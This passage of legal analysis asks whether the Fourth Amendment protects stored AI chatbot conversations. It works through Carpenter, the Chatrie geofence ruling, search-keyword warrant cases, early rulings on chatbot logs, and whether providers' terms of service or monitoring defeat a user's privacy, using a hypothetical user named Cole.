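The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of store robberies obtained cell-site records, which show which antennas a phone connected to and when. They used court orders under the Stored Communications Act, which required less than probable cause. One carrier produced 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's records, and police had an order for seven days of records from another. The Court held, 5 to 4, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search.

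Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there was "a world of difference" between a chronicle of someone's movements and the limited information in *Smith* and *Miller*. He also wrote that Carpenter had not really shared his location, because phones are indispensable to modern life and create the records simply by operating, so the only way to avoid making them is to stop using a phone. Roberts called the decision narrow, and it did not overrule either older case.

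Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented but suggested that the doctrine may not reach the modern equivalents of a person's own papers and effects, and cited *Warshak* as an example. Protecting email content therefore had support on both sides of a closely divided Court. The justices did not say more about it for eight years.

### The Chatrie decision

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. He pulled out a gun, made the manager open a safe and left on foot with $195,000. Police learned that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone. They learned nothing else useful, and he remained at large.

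In June, officers obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The warrant covered a 150-meter radius around the credit union and required Google to release data in three steps. Google first produced anonymous data on the 19 users whose phones were in the circle during the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, inside and outside the circle. Officers then chose three, whom Google identified. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

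The data came from Location History, a Google feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, even when nobody was using the phone. It was accurate to within about 20 meters and could indicate which floor of a building the phone was on.

The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the regional appeals court, decided there had been no search. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split 7 to 7 on that question.

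On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, while Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. The Court sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. It declined to review the good-faith ruling, so Chatrie's conviction may well stand.

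Kagan refused to apply the third-party doctrine because of how much the data revealed and because Chatrie hadn't truly shared it.

Location History was more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. It logged a phone's location about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Timothy Carpenter's phone. The government replied mainly that two hours of data reveals little. Kagan answered that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer, and that the amendment has no exception for short periods, citing the short recordings in *Katz*.

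Kagan gave "sharing" its ordinary meaning, "wanting a third party to see or use it." Google received the data only because Chatrie was using one of the services on his phone. The government objected that Location History was optional and that only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, often warning that a device wouldn't "work correctly" without it, and didn't tell them how often it would record their location or that the government might get the data.

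Kagan also thought the government's approach was unworkable. Its lawyer had conceded at argument that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of users had the feature on, and she asked what would happen if a popular feature became less popular, or if only one age group used it. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone takes a deliberate step, such as sending an email or adding a calendar entry. In her view, people don't give up their privacy against the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

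In the passage most relevant to prompts, Kagan described Location History as a personal journal, which people consult and can edit for their own purposes. In that respect it resembles "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars," which a user reasonably regards as his own even when Google stores them. The holding covers only location data, so the comparison doesn't bind lower courts on email. But five justices treated email as the familiar case and reasoned from it to location data, so it is hard to imagine them letting police read email without a warrant.

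### The objections inside the Court

Gorsuch objected to the *Katz* test and even more strongly to the third-party doctrine. He doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in the records their pharmacists and doctors hold. He also could not see why Chatrie's location was "not truly shared" when Miller's bank records were, and wondered whether the majority meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial."

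He relied instead on property rights. Someone who gives his keys to a valet, or leaves his dog with a neighbor, lets another person handle his property for a purpose but still owns it. On this view, Google held Chatrie's data on similar terms, and the government searched Chatrie's effects when it made Google go through that data. Cole might have a better claim to his prompts than Chatrie had to a log that his phone generated, since Cole wrote the prompts himself. He would have a harder time claiming the chatbot's replies, unless the provider's terms assign them to him.

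Justice Alito, joined by Justice Barrett in most of this reasoning, thought *Miller* settled the case. In his view, Google was not a neutral custodian, because it used the data for its own business, including targeted advertising, and told users that it might share the data with law enforcement. Alito compared Google to a travel agency that advises a customer on where to go in exchange for keeping a record of the customer's road trips. A grand jury could have subpoenaed that record, and the customer would have had no ground to object.

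He also answered the property argument. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, and the police had asked a proofreader whether it placed him at the credit union, they wouldn't have touched the memoir. Google had likewise given the police a spreadsheet of facts and kept the files. That answer might help a detective who asked Cole's provider only whether Cole had ever mentioned the front desk, but it wouldn't help one who asked for copies of the chats.

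Alito's best point is about where the new line falls. Card payments reveal visits to psychiatrists and donations to churches, and people can hardly manage without cards, yet under *Miller* the police can still get bank records without a warrant. He placed Amazon purchases, Venmo transactions and Google search histories "squarely within the third-party doctrine," and Kagan didn't say where she would put them. In a one-paragraph dissent, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements that were public anyway.

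### A year of chats

Cole's divorce chats have most of the features that persuaded the majority. They reveal a great deal. Suarez and Mieczkowski observe that, unlike a search query of a few words, a prompt is often a paragraph in which someone reasons aloud and shows motive, sequence and state of mind. Cole can reopen old chats and continue them, much as Google's users returned to their timelines. If he typed them on a phone, he was using an ordinary app in the ordinary way. Before *Chatrie*, speakers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* made a similar argument for protection, that chatbot conversations are comprehensive and sensitive.

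Suarez and Mieczkowski warn defense lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerned location data. They would cite *Warshak* to argue that the Fourth Amendment protects the content of a message left with a provider, and *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the customer gave up that protection by sharing it. This approach is sensible, but it depends on *Warshak*, which binds federal courts in only four states.

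A prosecutor would point out that Cole chose what to put in his chats, including the mention of his medication, and could have asked a friend or looked it up in a book, whereas a phone records a trip to the clinic whether or not its owner wants it to. This does distinguish the chats from the location data in *Carpenter*, where Roberts put great weight on records that nobody can avoid creating. But the same argument would apply equally to emails and calendar entries, which people also write on purpose, and Kagan used those as examples of what a person reasonably expects to keep from the government.

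The prosecutor could add that *Chatrie* is about phones, which nearly everyone carries, and that Cole may have used a laptop. But it would be strange to protect a chat typed on a phone and not the same chat typed on a laptop, particularly since the provider stores both in one account.

### Is the model a tool or an addressee?

The harder objection is that Cole wanted the provider's system to read what he wrote. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) read the decision as depending on whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the customer shared it so that the third party could itself control and use it. On this reading, customers keep their claim if the company merely looks after their data, but they might lose it if they meant the company to receive the data.

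On a literal reading, Cole's provider is hard to describe as a steward. An email service carries a message to somebody else, and a photo service keeps pictures for their owner. Cole typed his question about the front desk so that the provider's own system would process the words and answer. He wanted a third party to "use" them, and the provider doesn't fit *Warshak*'s description of an intermediary because the message had no other recipient.

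The prosecutor would then cite the cases about confidants. During his trial in Nashville, Teamsters president Jimmy Hoffa talked about bribing jurors, in his hotel suite and elsewhere, in front of Edward Partin, a union official who was reporting to federal agents. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that the person he confides in will keep quiet. People seem to confide in chatbots too, and Suarez and Mieczkowski say this is why investigators value the logs.

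This is a serious argument, but *Chatrie* suggests a reply. People who turned on Location History also wanted Google's system to use their data. Kagan described the feature as giving them real-time updates on their commutes and recommendations based on their usual movements, which Google's software couldn't produce without processing where they had been. If that kind of use made data "shared," Chatrie would have lost. So "use" presumably means the company's use for its own purposes, as when a bank relies on a customer's financial statement to decide on a loan, and not computation the customer asked for.

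It also can't be enough that the company benefits from the data. Kagan accepted that Google used Location History to improve its apps, and Alito emphasized the advertising, but neither fact changed the result. A provider that trains its next model on Cole's chats is probably in the same position, although a court could distinguish a company that reads people's words from one that tallies their coordinates.

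Her list of private materials also includes documents, which supports the same conclusion. Suppose Cole keeps a diary in an online word processor and clicks a button that summarizes the latest entry. The software processes the entry much as a chatbot would if he pasted it in. It would be odd if the entry had Fourth Amendment protection before the click and none afterward. If the entry stays protected, then sending text to a model for a reply doesn't by itself remove protection.

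*Hoffa* is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Partin heard the conversation himself and chose to repeat it. A model isn't a person who can decide whether to keep a secret, so the confidant would have to be the company, and nobody there had read the conversations about the divorce. The detective also wants to compel the provider to hand them over, whereas Partin talked by choice. *Miller* allows compulsion, since the banks were answering subpoenas, but the customer first had to fall within the doctrine, and whether the user here does is the point in dispute. The conversations about the warehouse are closer to *Hoffa*, because an employee read them and the provider volunteered excerpts to the police.

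Some material in an account does look shared in Kagan's sense. If Cole had clicked a button to report a bad answer to the provider's staff, he would have wanted the company to see it. The same is true of a user who writes to customer support through a chat window. A court could treat those messages as letters to the company and leave the rest of the account protected.

Statutory law also lends the tool view some support. According to Stanford CIS (2026), Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, argue from the legislative history of the Stored Communications Act that a prompt is the "contents" of a communication under the Act even if there is no second party. Their argument doesn't decide what the Constitution protects, but if they are right, Congress didn't make the Act's protection depend on a second party.

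On balance, "tool" fits *Chatrie* better than "addressee" for chats that nobody at the provider has opened. A judge who reads the words "see or use" literally could still reach the opposite conclusion, and no appeals court has yet had to choose between the two.

### Search queries in Colorado and Pennsylvania

Two state supreme courts have ruled on the closest thing to prompts, the words people type into Google. Both cases involved a reverse keyword warrant, which makes a company identify whoever searched for a given term. (A reverse prompt warrant does the same with what people typed to a chatbot.)

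In August 2020, arsonists set fire to a house in Denver and killed five people. After two months and at least 23 warrants, the police had no suspects, so they used a warrant to ask Google who had looked up the address in the 15 days before the fire. Google refused to comply with the first two versions of the warrant on privacy grounds. It complied with the third by producing an anonymized list of 61 searches by eight accounts, which led the police to Gavin Seymour.

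The Colorado Supreme Court's *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023) protects search histories, mostly under state law. Justice William Hood wrote that a search history may reveal someone's religion or medical worries as fully as location records do. He held that Seymour had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his search history under the Colorado Constitution, under which the third-party doctrine has never applied. He acknowledged that most federal courts would reject the same claim under the Fourth Amendment.

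Hood's Fourth Amendment holding concerned seizure instead. A Google policy specialist testified that users own their search histories. By copying Seymour's history, the police interfered with his right to exclude others from it, even though he could still use it. Hood limited this holding to Google's terms and policies. If another court applied it to Cole's provider, the detective would need a warrant to copy the chats even if Cole had no expectation of privacy in them.

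The Colorado Supreme Court also held that looking for information online is expressive activity, so judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude," a standard from federal case law. That could help Cole against a broad warrant, since people explore ideas with chatbots at least as much as with search engines. Seymour still lost his pretrial motion to suppress the search records because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

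In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, decided in December 2025, the Pennsylvania court ruled the other way, though without a majority. In 2016, someone abducted a woman from her home and raped her. The police obtained a warrant for Google searches of her name or address in the week before the attack. Someone at John Kurtz's home had searched for the address twice a few hours before the attack, and his DNA later matched the attacker's.

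The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) describes how the seven justices divided. Justice David Wecht, writing for three of them, held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary search terms. He reasoned that people choose to type them, that they could telephone a restaurant or go to a library instead, and that Google had told them it collects the information. Justice Sallie Mundy agreed with him but declined to make it a holding because she thought the warrant was valid anyway. Donohue (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, dissented, citing Google's 85 to 90 percent share of the search market as a reason to think people can't realistically avoid it.

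Kerr, who wrote the post, thinks the question is close under *Carpenter*. But *Chatrie* came six months after *Kurtz* and weakens Wecht's reasoning. Asking whether a person could have phoned the restaurant is much like asking whether Chatrie could have lived without Location History, and Kagan rejected that approach. She didn't mention search queries, however, and the objection about "use" applies to them too, because a search engine's user wants an answer from the company's system.

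*Kurtz* may matter less to Cole than it first appears. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Overview of Commonwealth v. Kurtz* quotes the lead opinion as limited to "general, unprotected internet use," with a possible exception for people who take steps such as using password-protected accounts, as Cole does. The exception fits awkwardly with the rest of Wecht's reasoning, though, because a password keeps out strangers but doesn't stop the provider from receiving what Cole types.

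### The first rulings on chatbot logs

Judges have begun to rule on chatbot records, but on grounds other than the Fourth Amendment. The best-known ruling is in *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud prosecution in New York. Before his arrest, Bradley Heppner used Claude to work out defense strategy and later gave the results to his lawyers. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* reports that the FBI searched his home in November 2025 and seized devices containing the material, and that his lawyers identified 31 documents as protected. They relied on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer, and on the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims from the bench on February 10, 2026. Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI* (2026) reports that the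 written decision followed on February 17 and that Heppner had acted on his own, not at his lawyers' direction.

Prosecutors may cite *Heppner* to argue that chatbot users can't expect confidentiality, but the decision didn't apply *Katz*. The FBI had a warrant for the house, and nobody asked whether the government could have taken the chats from Anthropic without one. Privilege is also much easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection. A letter to a friend about a divorce isn't privileged, but the police still need a warrant to open it in the mail.

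A judge in Michigan took a different view of the software. Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti found ChatGPT to be a tool and not a third person, and so upheld work product protection for a woman representing herself. Cole needs that distinction, but the judge drew it under the work product doctrine, which mainly keeps a litigant's preparations from her opponent.

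Courts in civil cases have both ordered and refused disclosure of stored AI chats. In January 2026 a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in copyright litigation, according to the National Law Review. In June a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for one user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). Private litigants sought the records in both cases, so neither involved a police search.

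The case closest to Cole's situation, *United States v. Kim*, came the same month. A defendant accused of securities fraud asked a Manhattan federal judge to quash a warrant to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records, arguing that they would expose his defense strategy. The judge refused without ruling on that argument and left him free to claim privilege over particular items later. No federal court appears to have decided since then whether the Fourth Amendment protects such records.

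One reason courts may not decide whether the Fourth Amendment protects stored prompts is that the police usually have a warrant, since the Stored Communications Act and the providers' own policies push them to get one. In *Kurtz*, Chief Justice Todd (2025) said that a Pennsylvania statute appeared to require a warrant, noted that the police had obtained one, and saw no need to reach the privacy question. If Cole's detective gets a warrant for the whole account, the judge can also skip that question and ask only whether there was probable cause to read a year of chats about a divorce.

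## Whether agreeing to be monitored removes that protection

Suppose the detective reads Cole's divorce chats without a warrant, and the judge accepts that people ordinarily have a protected interest in what they type to a chatbot. The prosecutor can still argue that Cole gave up that interest when he opened his account. He accepted terms saying that the provider scans prompts, that its staff may read them and that it may report users to the police. On this argument, nobody who accepts those terms can reasonably expect privacy, so reading the chats wasn't a search.

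Such a ruling would reach far beyond Cole, since almost every online account comes with similar terms. Kerr wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just Published* (2024) that the Justice Department had been making this argument in federal appeals courts, and that a win would "largely defeat any claims to Fourth Amendment protection online."

The prosecutor's argument holds only if the notices cover what the detective did, Cole accepted them in some meaningful sense, and an agreement between Cole and a company counts in the government's favor.

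### What the providers tell users

In an April 2026 post, OpenAI describes its monitoring and tells users that "we notify law enforcement" of imminent and credible threats. This is the notice closest to what the prosecutor wants. But OpenAI's policy on government requests still ordinarily requires a warrant for the content of chats. Someone who read both would conclude that the police receive the conversations OpenAI judges dangerous and need a warrant for the rest.

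In *Heppner*, a fraud case, Judge Rakoff denied privilege to a defendant's Claude chats. According to Curl and Kshirsagar's *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), he relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which permits the company to collect users' data, train on it and disclose it to "governmental regulatory authorities." Curl and Kshirsagar object that Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many cloud services for lawyers have similar terms. If that wording defeats confidentiality, it also does so for ordinary documents kept in those services.

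Judge Reena Raggi (2024) quoted Google's general terms in *United States v. Maher*, a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Under those terms, Google "may review content" to find out whether it is illegal or breaks the company's policies, and may report violations to "appropriate authorities." Google adds that it doesn't necessarily review content and asks users not to assume that it does. Google also said it would share personal information to meet an "enforceable governmental request," which suggests a legal demand rather than an informal police request. In its brief in *Chatrie*, Google (2026) argued that its terms and privacy policy protect users from unlawful government intrusion, so it does not read them as a waiver of that protection.

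The prosecutor is therefore right that providers disclose monitoring and reporting, but none of this wording gives an officer permission to read whatever chats he likes.

### How much users know

Most people don't read terms of service. Kerr's *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights* (2024) cites an experiment in which researchers invented a social network called NameDrop and watched 543 people sign up. About 74 percent joined without opening the site's policy, and most of those who did open it scrolled too fast to understand it. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child, and only about 7 percent objected. Kerr also cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 91 percent of people accept terms without reading them.

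Neither study asked about chatbots or the police. Chatbot users may know more about what they agreed to than NameDrop's users did, because the Tumbler Ridge shooting drew news coverage of OpenAI's referrals to the police. But news reaches fewer people than lawyers tend to assume. When Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed people a week after *Riley* led the evening news, only 40 percent had heard of the decision.

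Cole won't win just by showing that he didn't know what he had agreed to. Courts give little weight to what a particular defendant believed, and they often judge consent by what a reasonable person would have understood. A prosecutor can argue that a reasonable person reads what he agrees to, or at least knows roughly what such agreements contain. Cole's lawyer can reply that a reasonable person clicks without reading, as nearly everyone does, so the click shows only that Cole wanted an account.

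### Why a contract with a company may not count

Even if Cole had read every word, his agreement was with the provider, not the police. The Sixth Circuit gave weight to this in *Warshak*, the 2010 email case. Steven Warshak's internet provider, NuVox, had reserved the right to access subscriber information to run and protect its service, but the court held that he could still reasonably expect his emails to be private. The phone company in Katz's day could also listen in to protect its service, and hotel guests and tenants keep their Fourth Amendment rights even though a maid or superintendent may come in.

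The court said that a contract might sometimes be "sweeping enough" to defeat the expectation of privacy, for instance if a provider declared that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails. Boggs doubted that this would happen often. AI providers now use quite similar language, so *Warshak* helps Cole less on this point than on the content of his chats.

In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), police found 49 bricks of heroin in a rental car that Terrence Byrd was driving. Someone else had rented it, and the contract warned in capital letters against letting an unauthorized person drive. The lower courts held that Byrd therefore had no expectation of privacy in the car. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Kennedy wrote that such terms concern "risk allocation between private parties" and have little to do with privacy. He added that few people would think a renter loses his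 rights against the police by driving on an unpaved road in breach of the contract. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Byrd was in lawful possession of the car.

Cole broke his provider's rules when he planned an attack, but under *Byrd* that breach shouldn't by itself take away his rights. The prosecutor, however, would rely on clauses about what the company may do with the customer's data. *Byrd* doesn't directly address those, because it concerned a clause about what the customer may do.

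The provider also closed Cole's account, which complicates the comparison. In *United States v. Cunag* (2004), a man rented a hotel room with a dead woman's credit card and a fake ID. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that fraud alone didn't end his expectation of privacy in the room. He lost it when the hotel discovered the fraud, locked him out and took steps to repossess the room. Kerr thinks it is an open question whether suspending an online account has the same effect.

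Cole's lawyer could say that a landlord who evicts a tenant can take back the rooms but can't give the police the letters in the desk. The detective wants chats that Cole wrote while he was still a customer in good standing. But a judge might answer that Cole could no longer open the account or keep anyone out of it. If closing an account ended the user's protection, a company could remove a constitutional right from anyone it banned, including someone whose short story it mistook for misuse.

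### The courts that treat terms as decisive

By Kerr's count, most courts that had faced the question by early 2024 had sided with the prosecution. Two of the best-known decisions came from the federal district court in Kansas in 2017. In *United States v. Stratton*, the court held that a user of Sony's PlayStation Network had no reasonable expectation of privacy, given terms that banned unlawful content and anything Sony "finds offensive, hateful or vulgar." In *United States v. Ackerman*, a case about AOL email that an appeals court had sent back to Kansas, the district judge held that AOL's terms had defeated the user's expectation of privacy.

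A year later the same court reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Irving*. The government argued that a convicted sex offender had no rights in his Facebook account because Facebook's rules barred him from having one. The judge compared him to a smoker who lies to a landlord to get an apartment. The landlord could evict him, but until that happens the police can't treat the apartment as open to them. The judge also noted that under Facebook's terms users owned their content, and that the terms didn't explicitly say Facebook would monitor accounts for crimes and report them to police. That second point would help Cole less, since his provider's terms do reserve the right to report threats. In 2022 the Kansas court returned to its earlier view in a case about a Twitter account.

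Kerr thinks the courts that ruled against users misunderstood precedent. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a union official kept his Fourth Amendment rights in an office he shared with several colleagues. He could expect his colleagues and their guests to come in, but not state officials. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), a case about a doctor at a state hospital, four justices said that an employer's practices and regulations can reduce an employee's expectation of privacy. The employer in that case was the government. Lower courts have since treated a public employer's written policy as binding. For example, a Missouri social services worker lost his claim to privacy in his office computer because the agency had told staff in its policy that they had none.

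Judges then applied the government-workplace rule to private companies. *Stratton* relied on a case about a professor at a public university. *Ackerman* relied on a California decision, *United States v. Wilson*, that had relied on cases about the networks of a public university and a federal agency. The Ninth Circuit later reversed *Wilson* without discussing the terms of service. Even *Warshak*'s phrase about auditing, inspecting and monitoring comes from a case about a federal agency's rules for its staff.

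Kerr's history is persuasive, and it matters in practice because lower courts tend to copy one another. But it doesn't settle the question, because a judge could accept that *Stratton* cited the wrong cases and still think that a clear agreement affects what a person can reasonably expect. Kerr rejects that view mainly because the Fourth Amendment limits only the government, so private parties can't change its protection by agreeing between themselves. He imagines two roommates who freely enter each other's bedrooms and then put the arrangement in writing, each giving up any expectation of privacy against the other. He says the document adds nothing, and the police still need a warrant.

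The example works because the roommates wrote only about each other. The result would be less obvious if they had written that either could let the police search the other's room at any time. Kerr argues that a roommate's power to let the police in depends on whether the two really share the space, not on what they signed. Under *United States v. Matlock* (1974), a person can consent to a search of property that he and the suspect both use and control for most purposes. A landlord and a hotel clerk lack that authority. Kerr suspects that providers also lack it for the content of messages, but he concedes that the answer is unclear, since companies scan that content for viruses, advertising and illegal images.

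He has changed his mind on part of this. In 2010 he thought terms of service might decide whether a user had consented to a search or had authorized the provider to consent on the user's behalf.

### What an agreement can add

Kerr holds that contracts can neither create nor remove Fourth Amendment rights. Justice Gorsuch's reasoning in *Chatrie* conflicts with the first half of that claim. He treated Google's agreement as evidence that the location history belonged to the user, relying partly on Google's promise to protect the data against unauthorized access and disclosure, which suggested to him a right to exclude others. Brent Skorup, in *Tech Companies’ Terms of Service Agreements Could Bring New Vitality*, also thinks such agreements could strengthen the amendment.

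If a generous agreement can help a user, it is hard to explain why a harsh one could never hurt him. Gorsuch's approach limits this harm. Under his valet analogy, a clause that lets a provider inspect Cole's chats for threats gives it permission for that purpose, but the chats still belong to Cole. A clause that transferred ownership of everything he typed would be more dangerous to him than any notice about monitoring.

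The Second Circuit ruled more narrowly in *Maher*. Google had flagged an image in Ryan Maher's email account by hash matching and reported it. The government argued that he had no expectation of privacy, because Google's terms reserved the right to monitor accounts for illegal material and inform the police. The court rejected the argument and adopted *Warshak*'s reasoning. In a passage that Kerr quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the opinion cites his article and says it "may well be" that private contracts have little effect on Fourth Amendment rights. But the court declined to lay down a general rule, and decided only that Google's warning that it "may" review content hadn't extinguished Maher's expectation of privacy against the government. Maher still lost because the good-faith exception applied.

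The Fourth Circuit also recognized an expectation of privacy in private cloud files in *United States v. Lowers*, a case about a Google Drive account, according to Daigle Law Group's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* (2026). The recent appellate decisions therefore lean toward users, but *Maher* depended on the word "may" in the provider's terms, and providers can remove that word.

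### Consenting to a search

If a court finds that a user who agreed to monitoring kept his expectation of privacy, the prosecutor can still argue that he consented to the search, which would make it lawful. Consent has narrower effects than losing that expectation. Someone who lets an officer look in his car trunk, for example, keeps his rights in his house.

In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a child pornography case in New York, the defendant had used AOL email and Omegle, a site that paired strangers for one-to-one chats. Both companies had scanned what he sent or received. Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to hold that their terms had removed his expectation of privacy. She reasoned that people can't take part in social and professional life without electronic devices, which almost always require accepting some terms about searches. In her view, if accepting such terms were enough to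 remove the expectation of privacy, either people would stop talking freely or the Fourth Amendment would mean very little.

Frank DiTomasso claimed that the companies had acted as government agents, so Scheindlin thought consent would defeat his claim only if he had agreed to let them search in that role. Omegle told users that it kept their internet addresses for law enforcement, but it described its monitoring of chats as a check for spam and "misbehavior," so she found that he had not consented to a search by Omegle as a government agent. AOL reserved the right to respond to illegal acts by "cooperating with law enforcement" and to disclose information relevant to a crime. She held that a reasonable person who knew AOL's policy would understand that he was agreeing to its monitoring even if it acted as the government's agent.

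The two halves of the opinion are hard to reconcile. If users have no real choice about accepting terms, it is odd to treat their acceptance as free consent once the terms mention the police clearly enough. AOL's wording is also a weak basis for consent, since a company can cooperate with the police without working for them. Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), the scope of consent depends on what a reasonable person would have understood from the exchange between the officer and the suspect. Kerr objects that someone who opens an account has no exchange with an officer.

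On appeal, the Second Circuit upheld the Omegle ruling because the company was a private actor. DiTomasso also wanted to argue that the national child-protection clearinghouse exceeded any consent when it opened his files. According to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Holds That Internet Service Provider Was Not a Government Actor*, he had failed to preserve the point, so the court didn't decide it. Cole would make a similar argument. Even if he agreed to let his provider look for threats on the government's behalf, he didn't obviously agree to let a detective read a year of chats about something else.

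### The warning Google didn't give

Prosecutors can use *Chatrie* to argue that AI users knowingly share their prompts. Justice Kagan reasoned that users hadn't truly shared their location history partly because Google's prompt didn't tell them how the government might get the data. "In those circumstances," she wrote, it was hard to see how anyone was sharing in the normal sense. AI providers have changed those circumstances. OpenAI publicizes its referrals and publishes a count of them, and its rules for making them have been the subject of lawsuits and a chief executive's apology. After all that, a user who types out a plan for an attack can hardly claim he wasn't warned.

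Cole's lawyer would start with a fact from Justice Alito's dissent: Google had told users in its published policies that it could share location information with law enforcement. Chatrie won anyway, so a warning somewhere in the company's documents evidently wasn't enough. The majority looked at what users saw when they turned the feature on. Most of what OpenAI has said about referrals is in safety posts and letters, which a new user never has to open.

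Kagan also gave a broader reason that doesn't depend on the prompt. She rejected protection that varies "app-by-app, feature-by-feature," partly because neither users nor officers could know in advance which data the Constitution covered. Protection that varied with each company's notice would be worse. Cole's rights would depend on which chatbot he had chosen and which version of the terms applied at the time. OpenAI, for example, loosened its referral criteria within a year.

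The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Smith v. Maryland*. Smith argued that he could expect the numbers he dialed to stay private because the phone company didn't normally record local calls. The justices replied that they wouldn't make a "crazy quilt" of the Fourth Amendment, with protection "dictated by billing practices of a private corporation." They used this reasoning against Smith, and a uniform rule can deny protection to everyone as easily as grant it. But *Chatrie* suggests that a user's private materials are protected even on a company's servers. If so, uniformity helps Cole, because a provider's choice of wording shouldn't reduce that protection.

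Incentives also favor keeping the protection. If a candid notice removed users' rights against the police, providers would have a reason to keep quiet about their referrals, since explaining them honestly would expose customers to warrantless searches.

The prosecutor still has the stronger argument on the warehouse chats. A person who knows that a company reports threats, and types a threat, has taken a risk much like that of confiding in someone who might tell others.

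### Three notices compared

Much of the disagreement goes away once the wording of the notice is fixed.

Google told Maher roughly that it may review his content. A user who reads such a notice knows that company employees might look, as a hotel guest knows that a maid might come in. *Warshak* and *Maher* both indicate that he still keeps his expectation of privacy against the police. *Stratton* and *Ackerman* suggest the opposite, but both are trial-court decisions that rest on weak grounds.

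From the notice "we report threats to the police," the user also learns that some of his words may reach an officer. This is close to OpenAI's position, and to the AOL policy that Scheindlin read as consent. But the notice covers only the conversations it describes. A reader would infer that chats containing no threat stay with the company, especially if the company also promises to demand a warrant for content. So the notice weakens Cole's claim to the excerpts about the warehouse but barely affects his claim to the chats about the divorce. It may not matter much even for the excerpts, because the provider found them and sent them on its own initiative.

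Cole's privacy claim would be weakest if the terms he accepted said "police may read everything." A private college in Pennsylvania had a computing policy close to that. It stated that students "cannot and should not have any expectation of privacy" in data on its network, and that the college could disclose their internet data to law enforcement at any time. Campus police investigating a dormitory robbery asked which accounts had been logged in to the wifi there, and the list led them to a student named Dunkins. In *Commonwealth v. Dunkins* (2021), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that he had given up any claim to privacy in the connection records by accepting the policy and logging on.

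*Dunkins* concerned records of which account connected where, not the content of messages. Its reasoning would extend to content because the policy covered all data, but Kerr would still reject it. He argues that a person opens an account to use it, and that it makes no sense to treat creating a private space as abandoning it. His argument is convincing when the sentence is buried in a long document that nobody reads. It is less convincing if the chatbot showed the sentence in large type before every conversation and the police did read along. Cole would then be much like a man who talks about his divorce with an officer in the room.

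Even then, a court would have to ask why every provider had adopted such a notice. If the government had pressured them to, the notice would resemble the televised announcement imagined in *Smith*'s footnote. If one company had chosen it freely while its rivals promised confidentiality, a user who stayed with it would have a weaker claim.

A chatbot that the government supplies is different, because the government, which the Fourth Amendment restrains, then sets the terms. If Cole had been a state employee using his agency's system, under a policy telling staff they had no privacy there, he would probably lose, as the Missouri social services worker did.

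## Why a company's own scan is not a search, and when it becomes one

Even if a judge agreed with Cole's lawyer that Cole could reasonably expect his chats to stay private from the government, and that clicking through the provider's terms didn't change that, Cole would still have no constitutional objection to the provider's own scan. The Constitution restrains only the government and those acting for it, a rule called the state action requirement. A company that scans prompts for its own reasons therefore conducts no Fourth Amendment search, however private the prompts are.

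The hard cases start when officials have some hand in the scanning.

### A break-in at a Pittsburgh office

J. C. McDowell ran the natural gas division of the Cities Service Company. The firm that managed the company fired him for alleged fraud, and in March 1920 one of its officers took over his office and put detectives in charge of it. While they were there, someone blew open two safes and forced open his desk. The company sent the papers, including McDowell's private ones, to New York. In June it gave the Justice Department a letter from the desk. The department also had parts of his diary, which recorded his commissions on the company's deals. Prosecutors planned to show the papers to a grand jury as evidence of mail fraud.

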